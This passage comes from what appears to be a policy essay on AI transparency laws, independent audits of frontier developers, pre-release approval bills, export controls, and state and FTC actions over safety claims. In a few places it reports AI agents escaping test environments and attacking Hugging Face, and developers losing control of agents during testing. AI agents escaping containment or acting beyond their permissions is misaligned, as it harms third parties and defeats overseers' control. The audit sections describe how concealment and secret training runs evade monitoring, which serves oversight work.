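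California's allies cited interests more concrete than curiosity. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology described parents who want to know whether a chatbot's training data contained child sexual abuse material, and companies that worry about legal liability for the AI they buy. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute also supported the state, although its main cause is free speech. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains its view that laws promoting accurate product information deserve a relaxed standard of review.

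On November 9, 2026, nine days before the appeal hearing, another panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. The judges let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. They treated these reports as factual commercial speech and credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But they found a duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions probably unconstitutional because it concerned other people's conduct. They reached the same conclusion about a law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk.

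The Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's climate disclosure laws helps AB 2013, since a developer's choice of data is part of its own operations. xAI can argue that the data itself often comes from strangers, but the developer has already collected and processed it and doesn't have to investigate other companies' operations. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court rejected California's claim that the climate laws would prevent misleading speech, because the state hadn't shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. A general complaint that AI companies exaggerate would probably fail for the same reason.

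SB 53 may be more vulnerable. The court objected to making companies predict uncertain events and judge how climate change should affect their plans, and a summary of catastrophic risk also involves predictions and judgments. California could answer that SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks and mostly report assessments they have already made, which looks more like disclosing an existing policy. If AB 2013 were upheld because it covers plain facts, that would not settle the question. A broad victory for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that such an outcome was unlikely but would do great damage.

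The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is a fair question because the law's list of topics is open-ended. The state could answer it more easily if the list were limited to the twelve topics it names. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and AB 2013 remains in force.

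### The FTC's proposed statement on steered answers

California wants developers to reveal facts about their training, while the FTC's July 2026 proposal suggests that developers might be deceiving consumers if they steer a model's answers to satisfy state law. The proposal follows from Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, which told the agency to explain when the federal law against deception overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order gave the example of a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to produce false results.

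Suppose a developer lowers some applicants' scores in a hiring tool to comply with a state law, and doesn't tell the employers who buy the tool. Defenders of the FTC's approach can argue that this meets the agency's ordinary test for deception, because employers reasonably expect the tool's best estimate, the hidden adjustment could mislead them, and it would affect whether they bought the tool. Employers would still not know about the adjustment, even though the developer made it to comply with state law.

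Critics can reply that no model has pure, truthful answers for a state to interfere with. Companies steer every commercial assistant through post-training, and an unadjusted hiring tool may reproduce past employers' prejudices while looking objective. Correcting that bias could make the scores more accurate. The FTC would need evidence of how the adjustment affected accuracy in a particular product, which the text of a state law couldn't provide. A policy statement also has limited legal force. It explains how the agency intends to enforce the law, but courts would decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

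The FTC's theory is strongest when the developer hides the steering, so the natural remedy is disclosure. Employers would have little reason to feel deceived if the developer told them how and why it adjusted the scores, and the developer could still obey the state. The same reasoning applies when a developer steers a model to please an advertiser, a foreign government or its own chief executive. This reasoning is also hard to reconcile with xAI's view that consumers care mainly about performance. If the reasons behind a model's answers matter enough to make silence deceptive, customers have a fairly good claim to see the specification.

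## The case for compulsory audits and approval before release

A published specification, like a safety framework or a system card, is the developer's own account of itself. Its reliability depends on the company's honesty and competence, so supporters of compulsory audits want someone else to check it.

Honesty alone doesn't make a company's self-assessment reliable. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores voluntarily, but until it did, readers had no way to find the mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons to doubt even a sincere self-assessment. People who work closely together tend to stop voicing their doubts, and a company in a hurry to launch pressures its safety team to narrow the tests or sign off early. Outsiders are less exposed to both problems. The paper cites testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American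 counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

Audits also avoid two problems with disclosure. Developers have good reasons to keep some facts secret, such as how someone might defeat their safeguards, and most readers couldn't interpret the rest. An auditor can study the secret material under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions.

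The argument for compulsory audits is that the riskiest company is probably the least likely to volunteer for one. A careful developer that pays for an audit also spends time and money that a rival can save by skipping it. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". They also wanted the government to set the safety standards, since an auditor who applies a company's own weak standard can only confirm that the company met it.

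### What an audit would contain

Brundage and colleagues divide an auditor's work into two tasks. The first is to verify particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. The second is to evaluate the company's systems and practices against criteria drawn from its own safety policies, the law and good industry practice.

The proposed scope is broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by models, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

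The paper says auditors must examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still be misleading. The company's main chatbot may be well protected while its staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. Engineers may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. The company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. The Hugging Face hack is a good argument for this approach, since it came from an internal test with the usual filters off, a danger that an auditor who examined only ChatGPT would have missed.

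Auditors need to examine computing hardware and decision-making as well as models. If a large training run appears in the computing records but the company cannot produce the paperwork for it, the company has either lost track of its own work or is hiding something.

How much auditors can learn depends on their access:

- **Black-box access** lets them send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer does, though they may also get to test several versions and switch off some filters.
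- **Gray-box access** adds part of the inner workings, including samples of training and testing logs, and lets auditors remove every safeguard to see what the model would do if they all failed.
- **White-box access** opens up everything, including the weights and the training data.

Auditors also read incident reports, risk assessments and records of decisions, and they interview staff. To protect trade secrets, they might work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. The testing environment should also keep the company from watching the tests, because a company that sees them could train its next model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper says auditors should draw an adverse inference, as they do in finance.

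At the end of an audit, the auditor writes an opinion explaining what the audit covered, what they concluded and why, and how confident they are. The board, senior executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The opinion should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. Anthropic changed how Fable 5 handled certain requests two days after launch, so an audit without an expiry condition could be out of date within days.

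### Four levels of assurance

A company could use the word "audit" for three weeks of testing or for several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests and the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
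| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, logs, internal records, interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Collusion and tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
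| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The AAL-2 opinion is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a system card.

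The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It treats AAL-4 as a possible way to verify an agreement between the US and China. AAL-1 audits were already possible in January 2026. The paper projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of that year and that the two higher levels might be feasible in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

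The cost estimates are very uncertain, but price doesn't look like the main obstacle. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of that revenue. The more serious limitation is that AAL-1 and AAL-2, the audits that are practical today, assume the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. They are therefore much better at catching carelessness than lies, even though people often support audits because they don't trust AI companies.

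### Illinois's SB 315

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law to require audits of frontier developers. SB 315, the AI Safety Measures Act, largely follows the California and New York laws on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. It also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

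The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, which Wilson Sonsini notes includes unredacted versions of what it has published. Within 30 days, the public gets a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. The act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

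SB 315 would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had to rely on OpenAI's public documents when arguing about whether the company had broken its framework. An auditor could have read the internal assessment of the model's autonomy, asked the staff who wrote it what they thought the framework required, and published a conclusion.

The law has two clear weaknesses. Developers still write their own frameworks, as they do under SB 53. And "generally accepted auditing standards" for frontier AI hardly exist yet, so auditors have a lot of discretion over what counts as substantial compliance. Lawyers also describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's obligations under the act, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers more narrowly to the framework requirements. If the narrower reading is right, an auditor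 might never check whether a company had reported all its incidents.

### What independence requires

SB 315 bars any financial interest between the auditor and the developer apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must be screened for conflicts of interest. These are good rules, but the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

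An auditor paid by the company it audits may be lenient because it wants next year's contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so an audit firm that offended one of them could lose a fifth of its potential clients. A public body could address this by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor at AAL-3 and above. At lower levels, they would rely on disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between developers and audit firms.

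Auditors also shouldn't assess their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article about the White House accord, points out that a firm that helped design a developer's controls has a reason to approve of them. The accord requires its signatories to hire an auditor by December 31, but it doesn't forbid this conflict of interest or define who qualifies as an auditor. Accounting had the same problem when Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

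Few people have all the skills an AI audit requires. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while professional auditors know how to test internal controls and weigh evidence, and that neither background is enough alone. Audit teams could include both. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting audit firms and creating an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

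Many of the people making these arguments would profit from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would probably send it more business. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of organizations that evaluate or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their arguments about conflicts of interest are sound regardless of who makes them, but their views on how much auditing is needed warrant more caution.

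### When a bad audit should stop a release

Under SB 315, a damning audit leads to an embarrassing report and perhaps a fine, but the model stays on the market. That would be tolerable for most products, because the company can recall them. A recall achieves much less after a model has helped someone release a pathogen, or after a thief has copied its weights. Some people therefore think a damning audit must be able to stop a release.

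The familiar comparison is with medicines. A manufacturer has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration can keep the drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, applied similar reasoning to AI in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. The comparison is imperfect because a drug company can test its drug on the disease it treats, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to test.

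*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would give the government some power of this kind. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
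| Who checks the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | A license for each advanced model | Government safety standards, with testing before internal or public use |
| Power to stop a model | The government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a release |

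The FRONTIER Act allows a model to go on sale unless the government intervenes, while the MONITOR Act requires government approval first. If the regulator is slow or understaffed, the FRONTIER Act lets dangerous models go on sale and the MONITOR Act delays safe ones.

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original with Trahan and four other members from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revised version drops that provision, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

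The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally. Tests required only before sale would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation. But apart from the power to issue emergency orders, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

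The same bill would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models improve. CAISI could require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as computing power, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster than people can follow. Approval before release wouldn't prevent that, since it could happen inside one company. Hashim and colleagues think the provision would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

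A limit on AI capabilities or computing power would be hard to enforce. People disagree about how to measure capabilities, so a limit on them would lead to disputes about which tests count. A limit on computing power is easier to define, but a company could evade it with a secret training run, which audits below AAL-3 on Brundage and colleagues' scale can't reliably detect. Embedded government evaluators might do better if they had full access to the computing records.

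Developers' own position is unclear. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

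### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already removed two models from the market without any of these bills. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

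A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable's vulnerabilities had led to export controls on its latest models (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Two weeks later, the administration partly lifted the ban but still controlled which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). It removed the remaining controls nearly three weeks after the original order, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

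On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". By July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Trump's June executive order gave the government no power to license models, and Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. Export controls gave the administration a way to achieve something similar. In a Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with rather different politics, also describes it as a de facto approval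 regime.

The rules of this system remain secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that outsiders still didn't know, including which models the government's testing framework covers, who may read the framework and whether a developer may share a model with a foreign government. A license normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate its return to the market, and its competitors couldn't learn from the episode what they needed to do differently.

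### Objections and replies

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed SB 315 on the grounds that no industry yet exists to perform these audits. According to Tech Jack Solutions, it said there are no standard methods, no credentialed auditors and no agreement on what evidence is sufficient. This is true, but partly because there is little demand. Few firms will train frontier AI auditors until somebody has to hire them, and Illinois has given them until 2028. With so few developers to audit, the country needs perhaps a few hundred good auditors, which is difficult but achievable.

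The shortage is a better argument against approval before release than against audits. If auditors are scarce, audits may be late or superficial, but an understaffed licensing office would have to either delay models or approve them with little scrutiny. The Institute for Security and Technology says one proposed release gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also suggests that with so few labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. That accountability would be essential, because verifiers who compete only for developers' business have a reason to be lenient.

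Auditors can be captured by the companies they audit even when nobody has a direct financial conflict. Auditors and developers come from the same small profession, and an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI may hesitate to criticize it. Government evaluators who spend every day in a company's offices may gradually adopt its view of what is normal. Waiting periods, staff rotation and an outside body that reviews the auditors' work should reduce this problem, though finance has used similar measures for years and still has audit failures.

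Many opponents worry most about delay. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". In the June episode, Anthropic lost nearly three weeks and OpenAI lost twelve days. These are serious delays in this industry, but they are well short of the six months that critics of licensing imagine. A formal process could take longer, however, and a proper AAL-2 audit takes months.

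Audits don't all have to happen at release. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters, such as governance and security, once or twice a year, reviewing big decisions when they occur, and monitoring the model's behavior continuously. An auditor who already knew the company well would have much less to learn about each new model. In Cody's account, the ban was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Blocking a model does little good if anyone can download an equally dangerous one from China. That is a reason to require approval only for models clearly ahead of what is already available.

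Political misuse worries people on both the left and the right. The James Madison Institute notes that when the government can block a developer's revenue, it can extract concessions, which might at first concern safety and later what a model may say. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The Anthropic case makes such misuse easier to believe. The administration had been fighting the company for months over military uses of Claude, and Transformer suspected that the ban had more to do with the feud than with the model.

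Supporters of licensing can reply that the lack of a licensing law didn't protect Anthropic. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge, none of which the company was guaranteed in June. Conner wants disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model. These protections would help, but a company losing millions of dollars a day may give in before a court rules, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

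This objection also affects who should do the checking. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would be more independent of the companies than private auditors are, but less independent of the president. A law could require both and let the government block a model only after an outside auditor has published an adverse finding. Officials would then find it harder to invent a safety problem as a pretext for blocking a model from a company they disliked, though an emergency power to skip the auditor would weaken this protection.

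## When a claim about safety counts as false

An auditor or a court can't decide whether a safety claim is false until somebody decides what it means. Nobody has settled what would make a chatbot safe, though engineers agree fairly well about bridges. Developers can therefore argue that their safety statements are opinions, forecasts or vague praise, which can't be false in the way that "98 percent accurate" can. State attorneys general reply that parents and patients take these statements literally.

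Calling a statement an opinion gives a developer only limited protection. Under the FTC's 1983 deception statement, an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, misrepresents its basis, or words it so that people reasonably take it as fact. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about statements to investors in *Omnicare* (2015), using the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The company may sincerely believe this, but investors would assume that somebody had checked. By the same logic, readers of Anthropic's judgment that the risk from misalignment was "very low" can assume that the company investigated properly and wasn't ignoring contrary findings by its own staff. A forecast isn't a lie just because it turns out wrong, but it needs a reasonable basis.

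Vague praise can also become a factual claim through its context. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was harmless on its own, but misleading once Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it couldn't show that the slogan affected what people bought. Courts have treated claims about safety more seriously. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, a judge let investors sue over the company's assurances about safety, which it had supported with accident rates.

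### One chatbot and three claims

Suppose a developer is choosing between three advertisements for a chatbot: "Our model is safe", "Safe for teenagers" and "Refuses 99% of requests for weapons instructions in our tests".

The claim "Our model is safe" is vague. A reasonable customer might take it to mean that ordinary use won't hurt them, and that the company has looked for serious dangers and dealt with whatever it found. They probably wouldn't expect the chatbot never to give a harmful answer, just as nobody expects a safe car to be incapable of hurting people. To substantiate the claim, the developer would need tests that resemble real use, and records of complaints and incidents since the product's release. One bad answer wouldn't refute the claim, but internal messages showing that staff had found a common and serious danger and that the company launched anyway would come much closer.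 The developer's lawyers would call the claim puffery, and they might well win if it appeared alone on a billboard. To counter this argument, a regulator would probably want a survey of what customers thought the claim meant.

"Safe for teenagers" is harder to dismiss as puffery because it implies that the developer considered teenagers in particular and that its safeguards against sexual content or advice on self-harm work for them. To support it, the developer would need to test long conversations, since a safeguard that works on the first message may fail on the two-hundredth. It would also need evidence of how reliably it can tell which users are teenagers. If testers posing as 14-year-olds regularly got help hiding an eating disorder, the claim would be false. But if they got it once in 5,000 conversations, a court would have to decide what failure rate still counts as safe, since the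 advertisement doesn't specify one.

The claim about weapons gives a number, so it is the easiest to check. Taken literally, it covers only tests the developer has already run. To prove it, the developer would need to show the list of requests, the answers, the rule for what counts as a refusal, and a record of which model version was tested. The claim would be false if the real figure was 90 percent, or if the developer had quietly left out the requests that used jailbreaks.

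A claim that a model refuses 99 percent of requests for help building a weapon could be true and still mislead people. A model that refused 99 of 100 requests might have a true refusal rate as low as about 95 percent, because 100 is a small sample. The rate also describes single requests, so a customer could be wrong to conclude that someone who wanted to build a weapon would almost certainly fail. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The developer could avoid most of this confusion by saying how many requests it used and whether the testers could try again.

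This gives companies an incentive to say "Our model is safe," because a regulator would find that claim the hardest to prove false, even though it gives customers the least information.

### The FTC's demands for documents

In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand for its public statements about how accurate its products were and what risks they carried. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency also requested any research on how consumers understood the products, and asked about complaints of the harms that OpenAI had listed in GPT-4's system card. The consumer research may have been the most useful item, because a company whose own surveys show that customers take "safe" to mean "suitable for medical advice" will struggle to argue that nobody takes the word seriously.

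The agency opened a new investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also includes METR, which tests developers' models. An outside evaluator's files could be valuable evidence because they may show what a developer had heard about its model before advertising it.

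On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. An agency spokesperson confirmed this but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. All public information about the contents comes from one unnamed source, who told Curi that the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and documents on privacy policies. The source also said the FTC plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later.

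These documents suit a deception case because the marketing materials should show what each company claimed and when, and the incident records should show what it knew at the time. Suppose a developer learned in May that its models could get out of a test environment, as several did this year, and in June told customers that its testing was fully contained. The FTC could make its case from two dated documents without deciding how safe an AI model ought to be. The FTC has not accused either company of anything, and its demand for documents means only that it wants to investigate.

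### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Several states have gone further and sued. Florida was first, on June 1, 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Altman personally under its law against deceptive and unfair practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceiving consumers by:

- falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe, including by describing safety as core to OpenAI's mission
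- falsely presenting it as able to carry out complex tasks
- giving it false human characteristics, such as emotive language and the use of "I"
- falsely claiming that it goes through adequate safety testing
- failing to warn people of its dangers

A court could easily treat the statement about OpenAI's mission as vague praise. The statement describes what the company cares about, so frequent wrong answers from ChatGPT wouldn't show that it is false. Florida also alleges that the company knowingly put profit ahead of safety, and internal evidence of that would help its case more than ChatGPT's errors would.

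The complaint about human characteristics is more unusual because it treats the chatbot's own output as a claim by the company. If a court agreed, OpenAI might be responsible for anything misleading that ChatGPT tells a customer about itself. Regulators would then have an enormous number of statements to examine, and no developer could review them all in advance.

Florida's case looks better where OpenAI aimed its advertising at a particular group or use. The state cites a LinkedIn post saying that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default. "Helps" is a cautious word, but "by default" implies that parents don't have to do anything. Florida alleges that the parental controls work only if a family links its accounts, and that the free version has no age verification. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had built "age prediction". Both statements could be true,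 since software that guesses a user's age doesn't verify it. This part of the dispute is factual, because a court could find out how often the software guesses wrong.

The state also objects to social media posts that encouraged people to manage their healthcare with ChatGPT but didn't mention that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can answer that it has long warned users of this in a notice beneath the chat box. But the FTC has usually held that a later disclosure doesn't cure a misleading advertisement, and a state court might well agree.

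Some of Florida's evidence doesn't closely fit its claims. It cites an international study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45 percent of the time, and a simulation in which chatbots often endorsed troubled teenagers' bad ideas. Both covered several companies' products, so the overall figures don't show how ChatGPT did. A more relevant randomized study found that people who used AI for medical advice did no better at identifying a condition than people who didn't. A court would still need to know whether the study tested the version OpenAI was advertising.

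*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that by mid-June several more states had jointly subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users, and that the company promised to respond "constructively". By October 16, at least eight states were suing OpenAI. Seven of them (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) had filed separate suits on October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands. The states say that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and that it could have foreseen the harm to teenagers and the attacks by rogue agents, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

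OpenAI replied to the October suits that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said outside experts review its policies, nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures don't really answer the accusation, because the teenagers in danger may be a small minority who talk to the chatbot for hours, and an average would hide them. OpenAI may have a better argument about timing. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. That wouldn't excuse a false claim made in March, but it could weaken the case for an order about the current product. However, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found in October that some of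 the new protections don't work as intended.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

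A company's claims about its own procedures are good ones to challenge. Even if "robust" is a matter of opinion, a promise to monitor tests implies that somebody is watching, and OpenAI's logs should show whether anybody was. California may find it harder to prove materiality. A person who pays for ChatGPT to plan vacations might not care much how OpenAI contains its experiments, although a company that gives the same models access to its computer systems probably would. The state also sued for public nuisance, which depends on the danger to the public and doesn't require a false statement.

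All of these are allegations. The one reported ruling is procedural. Dickerson (2026) writes in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September. The lawsuits under state law could therefore lead to different definitions of "safe" in different states.

The possible penalties are much larger than anything the FTC can impose for a first offense. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including those where the company should have known it was deceiving people. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas is seeking the same amount per violation. If a court counted each of a million users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 billion, though a judge could count far fewer.

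Arkansas has also asked for a pause on OpenAI's testing of advanced models, and on September 28 Florida asked a judge to halt the development of new ones until OpenAI adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). These requests don't fit a deception case very well. The usual remedy for a false claim is to withdraw or correct it, which OpenAI could do without changing its models. To justify a halt, the states will have to rely on their other theories, such as unfairness, negligence or nuisance, and prove that the models themselves are dangerous.

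### SB 53's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't apply if the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", according to the text from Public.Law.

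A developer has to satisfy both halves of that exception. If its chief executive sincerely believes that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but nobody has tested it, the statement was in good faith but probably wasn't reasonable. If the tests looked reassuring but staff had privately told the executive they were worthless, the statement might look reasonable to an outsider but wasn't in good faith. A developer that tested carefully, reported the result honestly and turned out to be wrong would be protected. This is more forgiving than the FTC's test, under which a company can deceive people without meaning to.

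In another respect the clause is broader than consumer law. It covers more than advertising, and the state doesn't have to show that a statement was likely to affect anyone's purchase, so it could cover a system card that few customers read. But it applies only to catastrophic risk, so it would not cover the chatbot advertisement that says "Safe for teenagers." It would probably cover the claim about weapons if the tests involved weapons of mass destruction. It might cover "Our model is safe" if readers would take that as a claim about catastrophic risk too.

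The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) reported, shows how the exception might work. If OpenAI sincerely believed its reading of the framework's ambiguous wording, the state would have to argue that the reading was unreasonable. This defense will be easier for a developer with a vague framework, because more readings will be reasonable.

The first page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a case on violations of other laws, so the state could still rely on SB 53.

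### Whether liability makes companies say less

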